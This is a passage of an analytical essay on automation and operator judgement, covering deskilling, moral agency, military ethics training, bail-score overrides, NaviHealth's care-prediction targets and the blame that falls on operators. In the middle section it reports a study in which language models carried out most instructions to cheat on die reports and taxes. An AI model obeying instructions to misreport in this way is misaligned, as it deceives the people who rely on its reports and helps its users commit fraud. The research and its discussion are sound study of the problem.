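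Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. Any deskilling may therefore disappear once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss, since its margin of error allows for a fall to about 23 per cent among the experienced doctors. The inexperienced doctors also gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

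*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. This is harder to reconcile with the Polish result, because the Japanese doctors also kept using AI in other examinations.

An operator who works with a targeting aid every day is more like the Polish and Japanese doctors than the Norwegian doctors in the final phase. But the three studies measured how well doctors found growths without AI. They didn't test whether long use makes people worse at rejecting a wrong recommendation.

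### Practical wisdom

An operator could stay good at reading a video while getting worse at judging whether two bystanders are too many. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that machines could weaken people's moral skills as well as their technical ones.

Her argument relies on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to work out what is good to do in a particular situation and do it. This takes more than knowing rules, since an operator may know that the law forbids excessive harm to civilians and still be unable to tell whether a particular strike would cause it. Aristotle observed that young people can excel at geometry but don't seem to have practical wisdom, because it concerns particular cases, which people learn about from experience. He also compared virtue to a craft, in that people become builders by building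 and become just by acting justly.

Practical wisdom also requires good ends. Aristotle used "cleverness" for the ability to achieve any end, good or bad, so an operator who skilfully uses the targeting aid for revenge is clever but not wise.

Vallor argues that people develop moral skills by repeatedly making moral choices and learning from the results. A machine that takes away these opportunities could therefore prevent people from ever developing practical wisdom. Her examples include military robots and robots that care for people. If the targeting aid always weighs the expected harm and its operators only confirm the result, a new operator might approve thousands of strikes without ever having to decide how much harm is too much. Vallor doesn't think this is inevitable, and argues that technology could also help people develop moral skills.

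Vallor's philosophical argument is plausible, but she doesn't test it experimentally. The studies of pilots and doctors measured flight paths, navigation and the detection of bowel growths, not moral judgement. The chatbot experiments did measure moral judgement, but they found that advice changed people's opinions, which doesn't show that people lost the ability to form their own. There appears to be no direct evidence that people become worse at moral judgement after years of leaving it to a machine.

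Such evidence would be hard to collect, because researchers have no agreed test for whether someone weighed two deaths correctly. They could more easily measure whether operators still notice morally important facts, such as hands raised in surrender, or can still explain why they refused a recommendation.

Practice doesn't guarantee improvement. Aristotle wrote that people become bad builders by building badly. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target may be practising approval more than judgement, and working without a machine could also reinforce bad habits. Removing the targeting aid would preserve moral skill only if operators then had time to deliberate and a chance to learn from mistakes.

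### Freed attention and new skills

Automation could instead leave people more time for moral questions. *Ontological deskilling* summarises the view that automating repetitive tasks frees doctors for complex reasoning and for their patients. There is some evidence that automation frees people for other work. The students with the spacecraft aids reported a lower workload and did better at their other tasks than those who worked by hand. An operator who no longer has to find the truck on a map could spend longer considering the bystanders.

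Whether people use the time this way depends partly on their employer, who may give them more cases instead. A machine can also draw attention to the wrong things. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors found large adenomas and cancers more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors by encouraging them to look for trivial growths. But the patients in the two sets of rooms may have differed, despite the researchers' efforts to match them.

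Others argue that losing old skills does no harm because people gain new ones. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of these complications without opening it. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* suggests that doctors' core skill may shift from memorising facts to checking what AI produces and overseeing it ethically. It also warns of "never-skilling", in which trainees fail to develop sound judgement because AI spares them the effort of reaching a diagnosis.

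Chehade's example is a good argument against preserving every old skill, but it doesn't fit overrides very well. Surgeons could do without open surgery because they had another way to deal with the complications. An operator who has to catch the targeting aid's mistakes must judge the same things independently, or checking becomes a formality. In Rosenbluth's article, the gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad similarly argues that AI needs long-term human supervision because its performance can change, sometimes for the worse, as the world around it changes.

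### Practising without the machine

The obvious way to keep a skill that a machine has taken over is to practise it regularly. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow.

Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a brief return to manual control in 1996. Participants in a flight simulation did other tasks while an automated system managed the engines. Halfway through the second of three half-hour sessions, some of them took over the engine task for ten minutes. Afterwards, they noticed more of the system's failures than participants whose engine task stayed automated throughout. The experiment measured alertness within one simulation, so it doesn't show whether regular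 practice preserves a skill for years.

The colonoscopy studies offer rough evidence over longer periods, although they were not designed to test practice. Doctors in both Poland and Japan alternated between examinations with and without AI, and unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. Working unaided some of the time may therefore not preserve the skill unless people put in as much effort as they did before. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

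The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* reports that UC San Diego Health has nevertheless invested in simulation training, which doctors may use to practise without AI. Some medical schools have considered banning AI in the first years of training, which would more directly address never-skilling, the failure to learn a skill in the first place.

The American College of Physicians considers deskilling an ethical risk that doctors themselves are responsible for, according to Epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). But individual doctors can do little about a system that turns on automatically, as it did in the Polish clinics, so employers have to give them time to practise without it.

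A command post could have operators practise moral judgement on old cases with the program's recommendation hidden. They would decide whether the expected harm was excessive and defend their answers to colleagues and a military lawyer. The lawyer could correct an operator who misunderstood the rule on surrender. Feedback on how much harm to bystanders is excessive would be less reliable, and a unit that practised together could become more confident in a shared mistake.

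## Why can a well-trained operator still act wrongly?

Practising on old cases may help operators recognise a wrongful strike, but an operator who recognises one can still approve it. A competent person can act wrongly because of bad aims, weakness of will, obedience, group pressure or a mistaken moral belief.

### Four routes to wrongdoing

A well-trained operator can still act wrongly if they have bad aims. The vengeful operator in the targeting-aid case meets every requirement except having the right intentions. If the program detected the men's surrender and recommended holding fire, this operator could overrule it and order the strike. Skill makes such an operator more dangerous, because one who knows how reviewers work also knows how to write a report that will satisfy them.

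A weak-willed operator wants to do right and correctly judges that a strike is wrong, but doesn't act on that judgement. Refusing would mean arguing with a commander at the end of a long shift, so the operator presses "approve" and regrets it. Weakness can also lead an operator to overrule good advice. For example, the program might recommend holding fire and the operator might agree, but order the strike anyway in anger because the targets killed a soldier a few minutes ago. A weak-willed operator could have resisted, so they have less of an excuse than one who was too exhausted to control their actions, though it is often hard to tell which happened.

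Operators who feel no anger or desire for revenge may still act wrongly because of an order or group pressure. When a commander orders a strike over the radio, the operator may approve it, even if the machine recommends holding fire, because the decision seems to belong to someone else. Group pressure can have the same effect without an order. An operator whose colleagues have approved every strike that day may not want to be the one who let four fighters go.

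An operator with a mistaken moral belief does what they think is right. They might believe that people who live near fighters share the fighters' guilt, and so give the two bystanders no weight. This operator would overrule a correct warning that a strike would kill too many civilians, and would feel no remorse afterwards.

Different causes can lead an operator to act wrongly, but outsiders see the same button press in every case. The causes can also combine, as when anger convinces an operator that the enemy deserves no mercy. Telling them apart matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since teaching the law helps mostly against false beliefs.

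### What American troops said in 2006

Armies teach the laws of war, so soldiers' accounts of their own conduct are evidence of how trained people behave. The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006) describes a survey of American troops in Iraq, conducted between late August and early October 2006, in which mental health specialists asked about ethics for the first time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 41 per cent of the 1,320 soldiers and 44 per cent of the 447 Marines surveyed would allow torture to save a comrade's life.

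Sara Wood (2007) reported in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants by stealing from them, or by unnecessarily damaging their property, hitting them or kicking them.

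Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, told reporters that anger is a normal reaction to seeing friends killed. She said that the troops had not acted on these thoughts, and credited their leaders and training. She was right that people don't always act on their attitudes, and many who would allow torture will never commit it. But one in ten of the troops said that they had mistreated someone, so her claim can't be true of all of them.

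The survey's statement about dignity covered "all" non-combatants, so some troops may have rejected it because they suspected particular civilians of helping insurgents. The figure for troops who didn't agree also includes those who neither agreed nor disagreed. The figures on conduct depend on what troops were willing to admit, and the survey didn't test how well they knew the rules.

In the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a reply to Congress, officials called the American armed forces' ethics training the finest in the world but accepted that no training could "completely prevent violations of battlefield ethics". The Marine Corps had increased its values training for recruits from 14 hours to 41.5.

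### An ethics course in the middle of a war

A second survey in 2007 gave similar results, and the general commanding one division in Iraq ordered an ethics course for all his soldiers. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2011) evaluated the course in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers, who took it seven or eight months into a 15-month deployment.

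Officers taught their immediate subordinates, who taught theirs, until everyone had taken part. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Soldiers watched short clips from war films such as *Platoon* and discussed them with their leaders, who followed a script on topics such as looting, killing non-combatants and reporting a comrade.

The researchers compared anonymous answers from 397 soldiers who completed the 2007 survey with answers from 421 soldiers in the same brigade about three months after the course. They had invited 500 soldiers to the later survey.

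| What soldiers reported | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Met an ethical situation and didn't know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
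| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

All these changes were statistically significant except the fall in hitting and kicking. However, the study had no comparison group and didn't follow the same individuals. Soldiers who had recently heard what their leaders expected may also have given the expected answers. Attitudes are less likely to have simply improved with time, because in the wider 2007 survey, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer reported more unethical conduct.

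The results suggest that training can reduce wrongdoing, but they also support the wrongdoing claim. After the course, 410 of the 421 soldiers said their training had made it clear how to behave towards non-combatants. Yet 87 had insulted or cursed non-combatants in the past three months, and 21 said they had damaged property when it wasn't necessary. Even if the other 11 soldiers did both, at least 76 of those who insulted people and 10 of those who damaged property had said they knew how to behave. These wrongs are minor compared with killing someone who has surrendered, but knowledge evidently wasn't enough to prevent them.

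How much combat a soldier had seen was the strongest predictor of mistreating non-combatants. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once the researchers accounted for combat. This is consistent with weakness of will, in which fear and anger lead soldiers to act against their own moral beliefs, though combat could also change those beliefs. An operator in a distant command post faces less of this pressure but may still be listening to comrades under fire.

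Warner and colleagues attribute the improvement less to the film clips than to the discussions with leaders, which they think changed the units' culture. If so, the course worked partly through the same respect for authority that makes obedience dangerous, and a leader with worse standards could pass them on in the same way.

### Acting under orders

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported that 65 per cent of volunteers obeyed an experimenter who told them to give another person electric shocks, which were fake but which the volunteers believed were dangerous. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) used real shocks, though each participant helped to set a level they could bear.

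Participants worked in pairs and swapped roles halfway through. One had two keys, labelled "shock" and "no shock", and could earn money by giving the other a shock. In some rounds this person chose freely, and in others the experimenter said which key to press. A tone followed each key press after a fraction of a second, and the person who had pressed the key estimated the delay. People usually judge this delay to be shorter when they act voluntarily, so researchers use the estimates as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects.

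The first study compared 39 civilian students with 38 first-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The civilians judged the delay to be shorter when they chose freely than when they followed orders. The cadets' estimates hardly differed between the two conditions, and when they chose freely they judged the delay to be longer than the civilians did. The cadets' sense of agency therefore seemed low even when the choice was theirs. It made no difference whether the experimenter was a uniformed army captain or a civilian scientist.

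A second study tested 28 first-year cadets, 27 privates, and 30 senior cadets who had trained as officers for about five years and reached the rank of lieutenant. Like the civilians, the senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they obeyed. The privates resembled the first-year cadets. The researchers also measured the brain's response to the tone, which they interpret as a sign of how fully people process the results of their actions. This response was strong in the senior cadets and weak in the privates, with or without orders.

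Caspar and colleagues suggest that training people to obey weakens their sense of agency, and that training officers to answer for their decisions restores it. The study can't establish this, because it compared different people at one time and didn't follow the same people through their training. The senior cadets also had far more education than the privates, which might explain their stronger sense of agency. Selection is a less likely explanation, since the first-year cadets who stayed in the academy had a weaker sense of agency than those who left.

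The experiments also don't show whether a strong sense of agency helps people to refuse orders. Almost nobody disobeyed, so the researchers couldn't compare people who refused with people who obeyed. The senior cadets may have had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely, but they still gave shocks when told to.

People who give orders may not feel responsible either. *Only giving orders?* describes an earlier experiment in which people who ordered someone else to act showed a weaker sense of agency than people who acted by free choice. In a command post, the commander and the operator might each feel that the other was mainly responsible for a strike, and both might blame the program for recommending it.

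### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, flying a helicopter over the village, saw the bodies and then saw soldiers advancing on civilians sheltering in a bunker. He landed between the two groups and told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers. He persuaded other pilots to fly the civilians to safety and reported the killings to his superiors.

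Thompson served in the same army as the soldiers on the ground and had similar basic training. But he saw the village from above, belonged to another unit, and had not spent the previous weeks losing comrades to mines, as the company that did the killing had. Robert Maples, a machine-gunner in that company, is a closer comparison. He testified that Lieutenant William Calley ordered him to shoot villagers whom soldiers had herded into a ditch, and that he refused. Other soldiers obeyed. A court martial convicted Calley of murder. He said that he too had been following orders.

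An Army inquiry later found that the soldiers had received too little training in the laws of war. Better training might have led more of them to refuse, but nobody needs training to know that shooting infants is wrong. Maples and the men who fired had much the same training and saw the same people in the ditch, so they presumably differed in what they were willing to do.

### How machines change the temptation

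Someone who would never order a person to commit a crime might find it easier to give a machine a goal without asking how the machine will reach it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this idea in 13 experiments on cheating for money, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025).

In the simplest task, people saw ten die rolls and earned money for each result reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some reported the results themselves, while others instructed a program to report for them. Of those who used a program, one group wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is a two, report a two". Another chose examples for the program to learn from, and a third set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

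| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules | About 75% |
| Through examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Through a goal on a dial | About 15% |

The researchers think people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to state it explicitly. Part of the difference might come from how the researchers counted cheating, since they treated any dial setting other than full accuracy as at least partly dishonest. But the results held when they changed the dial's labels. A commander who would never order an operator to attack surrendering men might similarly tell a program to maximise enemy losses and avoid looking closely at its recommendations.

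Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. In the die task, it wasn't clear that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the machines were far more likely to obey. Across this task and a tax-evasion task, human assistants carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing lost them money. The four language models carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent.

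The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, so the exact rates may no longer apply. Explicitly forbidding the models to misreport a roll reduced cheating more than general reminders about honesty did. The stakes were also only a few cents, so the cheating is weak evidence about willingness to kill.

Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. A program may help people prone to weakness of will, because they can set its limits while calm and find it harder to abandon them when angry.

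A machine's recommendation also affects who takes the blame. Albright, who studied judges' bail decisions, argues that a visible mistake, such as the rearrest of someone a judge released, brings the judge less blame if a program had recommended release. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by half, and had an effect beyond that of the risk predictions. If operators respond in the same way, a recommendation to strike makes it more tempting to approve a wrongful strike, because some of the blame will fall on the program. A recommendation to hold fire makes it less tempting, because an operator who kills against advice will find the killing harder to justify.

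### Judges who overruled the scores unevenly

Bail judges are highly trained and have clear authority to overrule a program's recommendation. Yet Albright found that they overruled lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk scores.

The same pattern appears in New York City, where a program estimates whether people will return to court. Judges departed from its recommendations more often for Black and Hispanic people, according to a Data Collaborative for Justice study reported by the local news site Hell Gate. The researchers want judges to follow the recommendations more consistently and to get more training and feedback, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). They hadn't observed hearings or asked the judges why they departed from the recommendations.

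A judge may depart from a score for legitimate reasons, such as something a witness says in court. Judges also weigh the same facts differently. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* reports that 15 per cent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. When judges departed from a recommendation, it was often because they gave more weight than the program did to criminal history or the seriousness of the charge.

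Such differences could produce uneven results without any hostility towards Black defendants. But a judge could also want to treat them more harshly, fear more public blame for releasing them, or sincerely believe a stereotype. These are different routes to wrongdoing, and court records alone can't distinguish them.

Changing how a program presents its scores may not solve the problem. In the study *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, such a change did not have the effect the researchers had hoped for. The court professionals in the study were more likely to recommend conditions on release for high-risk people than for low-risk people if they were white, but not if they were Black.

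The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, narrowed the racial gap that their program would have produced. An override can therefore reduce unfairness or introduce it. The score itself may also be unfair, because a program that learns from arrest records may treat heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods as evidence of greater risk.

### Would machines behave better than soldiers?

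The roboticist Ronald Arkin cited the 2006 survey in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. He also thought that robots could avoid fitting new information to an expectation, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the rules. He did not claim that such robots would be perfect.

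Arkin's argument works best against weakness of will, since a machine cannot lose its temper. It is much less convincing against bad aims, because a commander who wants an atrocity could change the rules or switch off the governor. It also does not address mistaken moral beliefs. If programmers wrongly think that two bystanders count for little, every weapon that runs their software will repeat the mistake.

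In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who "perceives the world accurately, understands rationally, is impervious to negative emotions". Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, especially in combat. Heller accepts that compassion can restrain them, but thinks that stress and anger do more harm than compassion does good, and that compassion sometimes leads to bad results. He concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than people do.

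The evidence from Iraq and the Vincennes supports Heller's description of soldiers. His prediction about machines needs separate evidence, because human failings don't show that a machine can recognise a surrender in a crowded street.

Larry Lewis, the adviser on civilian harm who commented on the school strike in Minab, also stresses that people make mistakes, but he draws a different conclusion. In Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018), he describes how people misread data from a Predator drone and mistook a vehicle full of civilians for an ambush. He suggests that involving people more broadly may protect civilians better than having one person make the final decision to fire.

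### The case for keeping someone who can refuse

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object to them even if the weapons made fewer mistakes. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, held that a machine can't do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, and that a person should "decide afresh" each time. Heller replies that weapons decide nothing, because people have already chosen what kinds of targets they will attack. His reply shows that people decided on the kinds of targets, but Heyns wants a person to decide about the particular people who would be killed.

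In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to the British Parliament, Christian Enemark questions why supporters of autonomous weapons compare them with soldiers' past failures rather than with how well soldiers could behave. He points out that if soldiers' conduct got worse, the same reasoning would allow machines to get worse too. The ethics course in Iraq strengthens his point, since it suggests that an hour or so of discussion can improve conduct.

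Enemark also argues that acting well takes more than obeying rules. Soldiers have sometimes disobeyed orders for a greater good, or spared an enemy whom the law allowed them to kill. A machine that follows the law perfectly would show no such mercy. Heller could reply that the law does not require mercy, and that civilians would gladly exchange it for fewer unlawful attacks.

Refusal is harder for Heller to dismiss, because it can prevent the crimes he wants to prevent. If Calley had commanded autonomous weapons set to attack everyone in the village, no soldier like Maples would have been there to refuse to fire at the people in the ditch. Thompson could still have landed, but the weapons might not have stopped for him. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest, on a much smaller scale, that replacing people with machines can remove many refusals. Yet most people at My Lai didn't refuse,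 and participants in the drone experiments readily deferred to a robot, so a person's presence alone offers limited protection.

### Facts and values in the dispute

Several premises in this dispute are empirical. Researchers could in principle find out how often soldiers commit crimes, how often operators refuse unlawful orders, and whether a machine makes fewer wrongful attacks than people in the same conditions. Whether autonomous weapons make war more likely by putting fewer soldiers' lives at risk is also an empirical question. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to them, but points out that most modern weapons have had the same effect.

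Other premises are moral. Suppose tests showed that people make ten wrongful attacks in every thousand and a machine makes five. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths should prefer the machine, while Heyns could accept the figures and still object. The choice between comparing machines with average soldiers and comparing them with well-led ones is also partly moral.

Much of the disagreement would disappear if machines proved worse than soldiers, since neither Arkin nor Heller wants weapons that lead to more crimes. If machines proved better, the moral premises would matter most.

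But even if a machine complied with the law better than soldiers do, it need not replace the person who can refuse a strike. An army could require both the operator and the program to approve each strike, so that either could stop it. Suppose an operator would approve 30 per cent of wrongful strikes and a program would allow 20 per cent. If their failures were unrelated, 6 per cent of wrongful strikes would go ahead. If the operator approved everything the program allowed, the figure would be 20 per cent, the same as for the program alone.

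If an operator could veto a strike but not order one against the machine's advice, a vengeful operator couldn't overrule correct advice to hold fire, and a conscientious one could still refuse a wrongful recommendation. This arrangement would also block more lawful strikes, including some that soldiers under attack urgently need. Those lost strikes, and the time a human decision takes, are better arguments for removing the operator than human cruelty is, because an operator with only a veto can't cause additional wrongful strikes.

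## Who lets the operator refuse, and who is blamed?

An operator with a veto may still be unable to use it if the organisation punishes refusals. Each refusal might lead to a poor appraisal or dismissal, even if the operator is skilled and well meaning and the veto button works. Requiring operators to explain refusals but not approvals is a milder deterrent.

### A target of one per cent

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the medical news site STAT, investigated NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group company that manages older Americans' care after they leave hospital. Its program, nH Predict, compares each patient with 6 million others in a database and predicts how many days they will need in a nursing home. The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide public health cover, so each extra day costs the insurer money.

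NaviHealth's case managers gather a patient's records, run the program, and then press for more care or recommend that payment stop. A company doctor makes the final decision. Internal documents show that NaviHealth's target for case managers in 2022 was to keep stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 per cent.

The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the program allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay for 101. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man with a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, the group could have between four and five extra days in total. An association of nursing homes told a Senate inquiry about a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days after the predicted discharge. Keeping that one patient in care would take more than three times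 the group's extra days, so the case manager would miss the target unless other patients left early.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth dismissed her for missing performance goals, including this target and paperwork deadlines. She and two other former case managers said the company refused most of their requests to extend a stay. In 2021, after employees complained that a doctor kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor told them the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

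UnitedHealth denies using the program to refuse care or encouraging staff to do so. NaviHealth said the target was one of several performance measures and didn't apply to any individual patient's care. Lynch had missed other goals too. But a group's total can't fall unless some individual stays get shorter, so a group target still puts pressure on decisions about individuals.

Patients and their families have sued, and the *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the lawsuit also claims that patients who appeal against these denials win more than 90 per cent of the time. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit has no merit. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases, so even if the figure is correct, it doesn't mean that nine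 in ten denials were wrong.

The former case managers Ross and Herman interviewed for their report on the target were licensed therapists who had long experience of rehabilitation and regularly spoke to their patients. Several former employees thought the program was useful and objected only to how the company applied it. More training would not have solved their problem, because they could already recognise a bad prediction. A doctor could ignore their objection, and a manager could penalise them for making it.

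### What a penalty does to the decision

Simple arithmetic shows how a penalty can suppress justified refusals. Under the earlier rule for a single decision, an operator should refuse if p, the probability that the recommendation is wrong, is greater than 1/(1 + k), where k is how many times worse it is to follow a wrong recommendation than to refuse a right one. Now suppose that every refusal, right or wrong, also costs the operator s, measured in the same units as the harm of a needless refusal. An operator who gives this cost full weight refuses only if:

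p > (1 + s)/(1 + k)

If k is 10, a penalty of s = 5 raises the threshold from about 9 per cent to about 55 per cent. If s is 10, the operator, though no less skilled, approves even a recommendation that is certainly wrong. A conscientious person would give their own losses less weight, so the formula describes the strength of the temptation to approve, not what the operator ought to do.

The penalty has this effect because it applies only to refusals. If operators had to explain approvals just as fully, the extra work would be the same for both options and favour neither. An organisation that can't spare the time to explain every decision could ask for reasons for a random sample of approvals and refusals.

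Polish job centres had a similar imbalance. From 2014 to 2019, they used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. Clerks entered interview answers, and the program scored each one from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch. Clerks could reject the resulting profile, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics indicating that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

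A low override rate doesn't prove that people can't refuse, since they would also have little reason to refuse an accurate program. The clerks' reported reasons are better evidence. Having to involve a supervisor doesn't always deter people from refusing. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides and still rejected many wrong scores.

### The moral crumple zone

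The Polish clerks feared blame for overruling the program, but operators can also take the blame for failing to overrule one. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

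One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The control panel indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve was closed. Many accounts blamed human error, although the panel had misled the operators.

The idea is harder to apply when an operator is partly at fault. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and doing too little about complacency among its operators. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two to one,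 and its software made no allowance for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez could have watched the road, so she deserved some blame. But putting too much blame on one person's lapse can draw attention away from the decisions that made the lapse likely and left nobody to correct it.

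Albright found that judges face less blame for a mistake if a program recommended it. The bail program offered advice on a decision that everyone regarded as the judge's, so following it gave the judge some protection from blame. Vasquez, by contrast, was there to catch the mistakes of a car that drove itself, so any mistake she missed looked like hers. An operator who reviews a targeting aid's recommendations has something of both roles, and might not know in advance whether they will be blamed less for a mistake because the program recommended it, or blamed for failing to catch it.

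At NaviHealth, families screamed at case managers, who neither set the target nor made the final decision. Lynch got used to telling people she was only a messenger.

### Drone overseers with one option

People can also feel less responsible when a machine restricts their choices. *Don't blame me* reports an experiment in which 274 people watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. In each video the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. It left some participants with all six options, and others with four, two or one.

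During the first nine videos, the system never removed the right action, so participants with one option only had to accept it. They were faster and more accurate than the others. Participants with two options were not significantly more accurate than those with six.

In the tenth video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. People with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who gave similar ratings. People without a meaningful choice also felt less causally connected to the crash, meaning they were less inclined to say they had caused it or could have prevented it. They felt less knowledgeable too, as measured by whether they could have foreseen the crash and understood why it happened.

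The difference in knowledge is surprising because everyone saw the same kind of video and the same warnings. People with only one option may have thought less about what was going wrong, since thinking could not change what they did. Or they may have felt so uninvolved that they rated their understanding lower. If the first explanation is right, taking away operators' choices can also weaken the understanding they would need if they got those choices back.

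It is less clear whether participants shifted the blame to the machine. The abstract states that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change with the number of options, but the paper's results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

Participants with one option could still reject it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Rejecting it would not have saved the drone, so rejection was a pseudo-option, like a refuse button that doesn't work.

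No participant could have prevented the final crash, but those with six options still felt more responsible than those with one. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on whether they appeared to have a choice. If an organisation gave operators several useless options, they might therefore blame themselves when something went wrong. The researchers warn that designers may be tempted to offer such pseudo-choices. The participants were not trained overseers and no real drone crashed, so people who do this work for a living might judge their own part more accurately.

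### When is it fair to blame the operator?

An operator's own sense of guilt is not a reliable guide to how much they are to blame. It seems fairer to blame operators to the extent that they knew, or should have known, that a recommendation was wrong and could have stopped it from being carried out without an unreasonable sacrifice.

What counts as unreasonable depends on the harm. A case manager with a family to support may have some excuse for not risking their job to get a patient one extra day in a nursing home. The excuse is weaker if the patient still needs intravenous medicine and can't get it safely at home. An operator who approves a strike on surrendering men to protect their own performance appraisal has no excuse. The law on superior orders is similarly strict. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, an order excuses a war crime only if the person had a legal duty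 to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Accident investigators sometimes use a substitution test, in which they consider whether another person with the same training, information and workload would probably have done the same. If so, punishing the individual won't prevent the next accident. The test is useful for judging mistakes, such as those at Three Mile Island, but passing it doesn't excuse people who know they are doing wrong. Most of the soldiers whom Calley ordered to fire at My Lai obeyed, but that didn't make their conduct acceptable.

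Operators who can't stop a decision may still be able to record an objection or warn someone outside the chain of command, as NaviHealth's employees did when they complained to managers and later spoke to reporters. An operator who has done what they reasonably could is not to blame for the result, even if they were the last person involved.

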